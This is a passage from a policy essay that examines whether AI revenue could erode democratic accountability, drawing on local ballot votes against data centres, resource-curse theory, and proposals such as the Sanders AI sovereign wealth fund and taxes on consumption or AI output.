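Even if the government no longer needed people's taxes or labour, AI firms might still need customers. Kulveit and colleagues put American consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP. But people can spend only what they receive, and if their income came from the government, a boycott would be a weak threat against it. Holmes writes that demand in an automated economy could also come from exports, credit and government purchases.

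AI firms also need land, water, electricity and, in most places, permission to build. In a March 2026 Gallup survey that Holmes cites, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, and 48 per cent strongly opposed it.

On 3 November 2026 many of them could vote on data centers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites another count of 45, only one of which was decided in the industry's favor. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that more than 40 measures to pause or restrict construction passed, including at least 17 complete bans.

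Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures. An organiser in northern Florida said people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door.

The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for later projects but would not have affected the data centre already under construction. The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the vote as a simple referendum on data centres. Harwood is therefore weak evidence that voters welcome the industry when they get the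 chance.

These votes have already made companies bargain. Rogelberg writes that OpenAI and others now promise perks and community benefits to win over residents and local governments. This resembles a fiscal contract, except that people give permission instead of taxes in return for benefits. It also gives a say to people Bates and Lien's model leaves out, who own little and could not move their wealth abroad.

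But if one town refuses a data centre, the company may just build it in the next town or in another country. The power to refuse is most useful when many places use it at once, or when a site has something hard to find elsewhere, such as a good connection to the power grid. Once the data centre is built, residents can no longer refuse it, but local officials may find the company easier to tax because it has spent money it cannot recover.

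Higher levels of government could also take the decision away from towns. Holmes mentions compulsory purchase of land, federal laws that override local ones and emergency powers over the electricity grid. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to help the industry in this way, because governors are restricting data centres too. The federal government is more sympathetic, and it has a precedent in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local zoning powers.

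Federal politicians have so far removed only some of the obstacles to building data centres. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law that speeds up environmental reviews, gives developers more protection from lawsuits and weakens some state powers, for example over water quality. But Liu and colleagues point out that most data centres stand on private land and still need state and local approval. New governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting them.

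The White House has also promoted building data centers on federal land, which could avoid some local opposition. Olalde (2026) reports in *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* that a government survey found an area nearly the size of Montana that might be suitable. Twelve Democratic members of Congress want to limit or ban these projects, or to investigate whether officials stand to profit from them. Olalde reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who leads the White House's work on AI, has tens of millions of dollars invested in AI companies. Burgum says his ethics and financial disclosures are clean.

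Congress has also struggled to turn public anger over electricity bills into law. The House voted by a large margin for a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the power they use (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). In the Senate, Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, a Republican-backed bill meant to shield consumers from these costs (Sivak and Merino, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, 2026).

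The need for local permission gives residents leverage, and for now it makes the fourth premise false in the United States. But that leverage comes from laws that let residents hold a vote and require companies to respect the result. A government that had stopped answering to voters could repeal those laws, so the ballot measures are weaker evidence of what people could do without democratic rights than of what they can do with them.

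### What created representation and what keeps it alive

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend, because a right can outlast the bargain that produced it. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age to 18, partly because it was conscripting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended conscription two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Even if rulers first agreed to parliaments because they needed taxes, parliaments would not necessarily disappear once governments no longer needed those taxes.

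A government also needs votes. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, but parties compete hard for their support because they vote in large numbers. An elected government funded by AI revenue would still lose office if enough people voted against it. There is little good evidence that oil has destroyed established democracies, though few of them depended on it heavily.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but decide less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to advise them and to write and carry out laws, until neither they nor the voters had much control over the government. A government that needed little from its citizens would also lose less by restricting their rights. This is plausible, but the history of oil states offers little evidence about how elected politicians might lose power by relying on AI.

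Some critics reject the comparison with oil. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, responding to *The Intelligence Curse*, doubted the standard account of the resource curse and objected that Norway and the Congo, which Drago and Laine contrast, differ in too many other ways. Drago and Laine replied by quoting Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that countries with the same main export tend to develop similar states. But in the same passage, Karl makes an exception for countries that had built strong states before the export arrived, which would cover most rich democracies today.

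The reader was right about Norway and the Congo. There is better evidence than that comparison, but most of it is about how long autocracies last. It gives some reason to worry about AI revenue in existing autocracies, but it is a much weaker guide to what would happen in democracies such as France or Japan.

Another commenter thought that Drago and Laine put too much weight on slow economic pressures, and that people were more likely to lose control through an AI-enabled coup, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying would become easier as people's economic role shrank, and that rapid progress in AI could speed up the economic pressures. Both sides could be right, since a leader planning a coup would worry less about a general strike if machines did most of the work.

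This helps explain how a democracy could survive oil but not AI. Elections last partly because the losing side expects another chance to win, because judges, officials and soldiers would refuse to help a leader who cancelled the vote, and because people could strike or protest. In Norway, oil money left all of this in place, and the state kept taxing its citizens. AI could weaken several of these protections while its revenue replaced taxes.

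A government's need for its citizens may matter mainly when somebody tries to take their rights away, as Kuwait's emir did in 2024.

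## Public funds and taxes meant to share AI wealth

Several American politicians and AI companies want the public to own part of the AI industry, and some want every resident to receive a yearly payment from it. Such a payment would leave people better off, but whether it would help them keep a say in government depends on how large the fund that pays it is, who controls that fund and which taxes remain.

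### The Sanders bill

The most ambitious plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a 50 per cent tax on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. Companies would pay in newly issued shares until the government held half of all their shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 and give them to the government.

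Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the government an equal number. Suppose a company worth $200 billion raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $210 billion, so the government's half rises from $100 billion to $105 billion, although the government has invested nothing. The new investors will want shares worth $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $95 billion instead of $100 billion. That would be a serious cost for AI developers, which need a lot of outside money.

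The bill would also make the tax hard to escape. A company that moved abroad would generally still count as American if most of its shareholders stayed the same. Companies that also run other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business within 90 days. In Bates and Lien's terms, these rules would make existing AI companies less mobile, but investors could still put their next start-up in another country.

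A seven-member commission would manage the shares, vote at shareholder meetings and choose company directors. Each year Congress could spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's average value, less running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care, education and housing.

BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

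The idea is much more popular with the public. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc cautions that the wording of such questions can affect the answers. Support might also fall if people learned that their own pension funds hold many of the shares that would lose value.

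### Stakes that companies would give up voluntarily

President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that an executive order cannot create one. Federal agencies have instead taken shares in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Schena (2026) counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025 but finds little progress towards a fund.

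In June 2026 Trump said that AI companies could give "pieces" to the American public. Officials had discussed having the companies hand over shares voluntarily, and perhaps paying the returns to households, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. They had not agreed on what to do with the shares. *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that the government launched in July. The Treasury already accepts large donations of publicly traded shares for these accounts.

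OpenAI proposed its own "public wealth fund" in April, which would invest in AI companies and distribute the proceeds to citizens, The Financial Express reported. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake* (2026). The plan would also have required Google, Meta and Anthropic to give up shares, but Tom's Hardware noted that none had indicated they would take part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders in June that he supported public ownership of some shares but not half.

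### How much money this would be

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) bases its estimate of the fund's size on current share values. A 5 per cent payout from $7 trillion would be $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each of about 342 million Americans. The table applies the same payout to smaller holdings. It values OpenAI at $850 billion, the figure given in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

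| Public holding | Value | 5% payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares from the administration's 30 deals, at the original price | $27 billion | $1.4 billion | $4 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $35 billion | $100 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,000 |

Even these amounts may be too high. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. For the government to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because private shareholders would own the other half. If they paid dividends of 1 per cent of their value, which is closer to what large American companies usually pay, the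 fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) argues that the tax could also reduce the value of the companies. (The payment would be yearly, despite the headline.) The bill ties the payment to the fund's average value in a single year, so a 40 per cent fall in share prices would soon cut the payment by about 40 per cent, even though Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Alaska averages its fund's value over five years, which makes sudden cuts less likely.

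The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025. Another $350 billion from the fund would make up about 6 per cent of its revenue, far below the 40 per cent in Luciani's definition of an allocation state. To reach 40 per cent by replacing taxes, the fund would have to pay out about $2.1 trillion a year. Paying out 5 per cent a year, it would need to hold $42 trillion, six times Sanders's estimate. For half of the AI industry to be worth that much, the whole industry would have to be worth more than two and a half times America's yearly GDP.

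A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would therefore have almost no effect on how much the government depends on taxpayers, and even the Sanders bill would have only a small effect. The design of a fund still matters, because rules are easier to set before the fund becomes large.

### Taxes on consumption or on AI output

A government can share AI wealth without owning any of it. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption if wages shrink, and other researchers have proposed taxes on AI use or on AI companies' revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

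The United States has no national consumption tax. American consumers spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so a tax that averaged 1.7 per cent of their spending would raise the same $350 billion as the Sanders fund. It would also raise money from the start, whether or not AI companies made a profit.

A tax on AI output would have a much smaller base for now. If AI companies sold a hypothetical $500 billion of services a year, a 10 per cent tax would raise at most $50 billion. Like Loudoun County's tax on computers, it would bring in money even from companies that recorded their profits abroad. But it would fall most heavily on companies with thin profit margins. Unless it could raise its prices, a company with sales of $100 and costs of $95 would owe $10, twice its profit.

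### Would people still notice what they pay?

None of the share plans would abolish a tax. The $350 billion in the Sanders plan is about a seventh of what the federal income tax on individuals raises, so most workers would still have income tax deducted from their pay. The risk is that Congress would later use a growing fund to cut taxes. Trump's 2025 order listed lower taxes for families and small businesses as one aim of a fund, and Alaska abolished its income tax four years after setting up its fund.

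A $1,000 cheque and a $1,000 tax cut leave a household with the same amount of money. Under fiscal contract theory, the cheque is better for accountability, because people who still pay the full tax may be more likely to ask how it is spent. The experiment in Blora weakly supports this, since the simulated tax made people slightly more interested in monitoring the budget.

A consumption tax could also keep people aware of what they pay. American shops usually add sales tax at the till, so a national tax added the same way would be easier to notice than the Gulf's value added taxes. But if people lived mostly on government payments, they would pay the tax with money the government had just given them. They might still resent waste, as Martin's work on loss aversion suggests, but they could hardly threaten the government by refusing to pay. A tax on AI output would give them even less leverage,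 because only the companies would see the bill.

### Who would control the money?

The Sanders bill gives Congress most of the control over spending. It only authorises payments, so nobody would receive anything until Congress passed a further law. Congress could also spend the money on hospitals and send no cheques. This control is a reasonable safeguard against a president who wanted to use the fund to reward supporters, but it means the bill does not guarantee the $1,000.

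Control over the companies is less secure. The president would appoint the commission's members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, it would draw up every list, although no more than four of the seven members could belong to the same party. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. However, in 2025 Trump dismissed members of several agencies with similar protection, so this rule may not keep the commission independent.

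The administration's existing deals involve fewer checks. Agencies negotiated them one by one, and Schena finds no rule that would direct income from AI shares to people who lose work to AI. The president still cannot spend this income without Congress, so the shares are not much like Philip II's silver. But they do give the president influence over companies, which requires no vote.

Trump Accounts would raise the least concern about who controls the money. Once shares belonged to individual children, a later government could not easily take them back, and the state would have no new income. But the accounts would do nothing for adults and would not replace lost revenue from wage taxes.

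### Would a dividend make people watch the fund?

Alaskans have fought hard for their dividend, which Schena reports is $1,200 for 2026, but have sometimes put the fund at risk by demanding larger payments. A national fund could face the same pressure, especially if company dividends covered only $200 of a promised $1,000. The Sanders bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make up the difference, but voters could demand it. People are unlikely to watch a fund closely for $6 a year, roughly what 5 per cent of OpenAI would provide.

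The bill also describes AI as a public resource built from people's books, songs, conversations and ideas. People who believed this might feel that the money was theirs, but the Ugandan survey suggests that this feeling would do little to make them politically active.

A dividend would give people another reason to watch AI companies, but not necessarily to protect safety or their own rights. If a new safety rule reduced the companies' value by 10 per cent, each person's payment under the Sanders plan would fall by about $100 a year, or $400 for a family of four. Some industry leaders, and apparently Trump, think the public would like AI more if everyone shared in the wealth, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Voters who now reject data centres might then accept them and give up some of their leverage over the companies.

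### Can a shareholder still regulate?

DeHaven warns that a government cannot stay neutral towards companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute fears that officials would care more about the investment's returns than about protecting the public.

But the government already has a financial interest in these companies' profits, because it taxes them at 21 per cent. If it also owned a share s of a company, its total claim on each $100 of profit would be

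21 + 79s.

A rule that cost a company $100 million in profit would cost the government $21 million now, about $25 million if it held a 5 per cent stake and $60.5 million if it held 50 per cent. A 5 per cent stake therefore adds little to the existing conflict of interest, unless politicians come to treat the share price as a measure of their own success. A 50 per cent stake would tempt the government much more to protect the company's profits.

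The Sanders bill tries to deal with this by telling the government's directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the expense of profit. Reason objects that companies run this way might not earn enough to support the fund. A commission that blocked a profitable but dangerous product would indeed reduce the public's payments. The bill also bars the fund from rescuing failing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. A government that owned half of them would have more reason to do so.

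Companies might also use the government's stake to protect themselves. American Action Forum expects them to seek better access to government contracts and rules that keep out new competitors. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. The timing of OpenAI's reported offer fits this suspicion, since it came days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. But Altman first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, so the delay cannot have been the original reason.

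Supporters of public ownership are more worried about leaving these decisions to the companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that the main issue is whether the public will have any say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They criticise the Trump administration for making its deals with little or no public discussion, but note that governments in Europe and Asia have long owned shares in major companies. Their argument is a good reason to consider voting shares as well as dividends. It gives less support to a stake negotiated privately between a president and a chief executive, because the public would have no more say over the shares than over the company.

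Norway shows that a state can own most of a company and still regulate it. In 1972 it set up a state oil company and a separate petroleum regulator, so that the people responsible for the company's profits would not also write its rules. The United States could likewise keep AI regulators separate from whoever managed any shares it held in AI companies.
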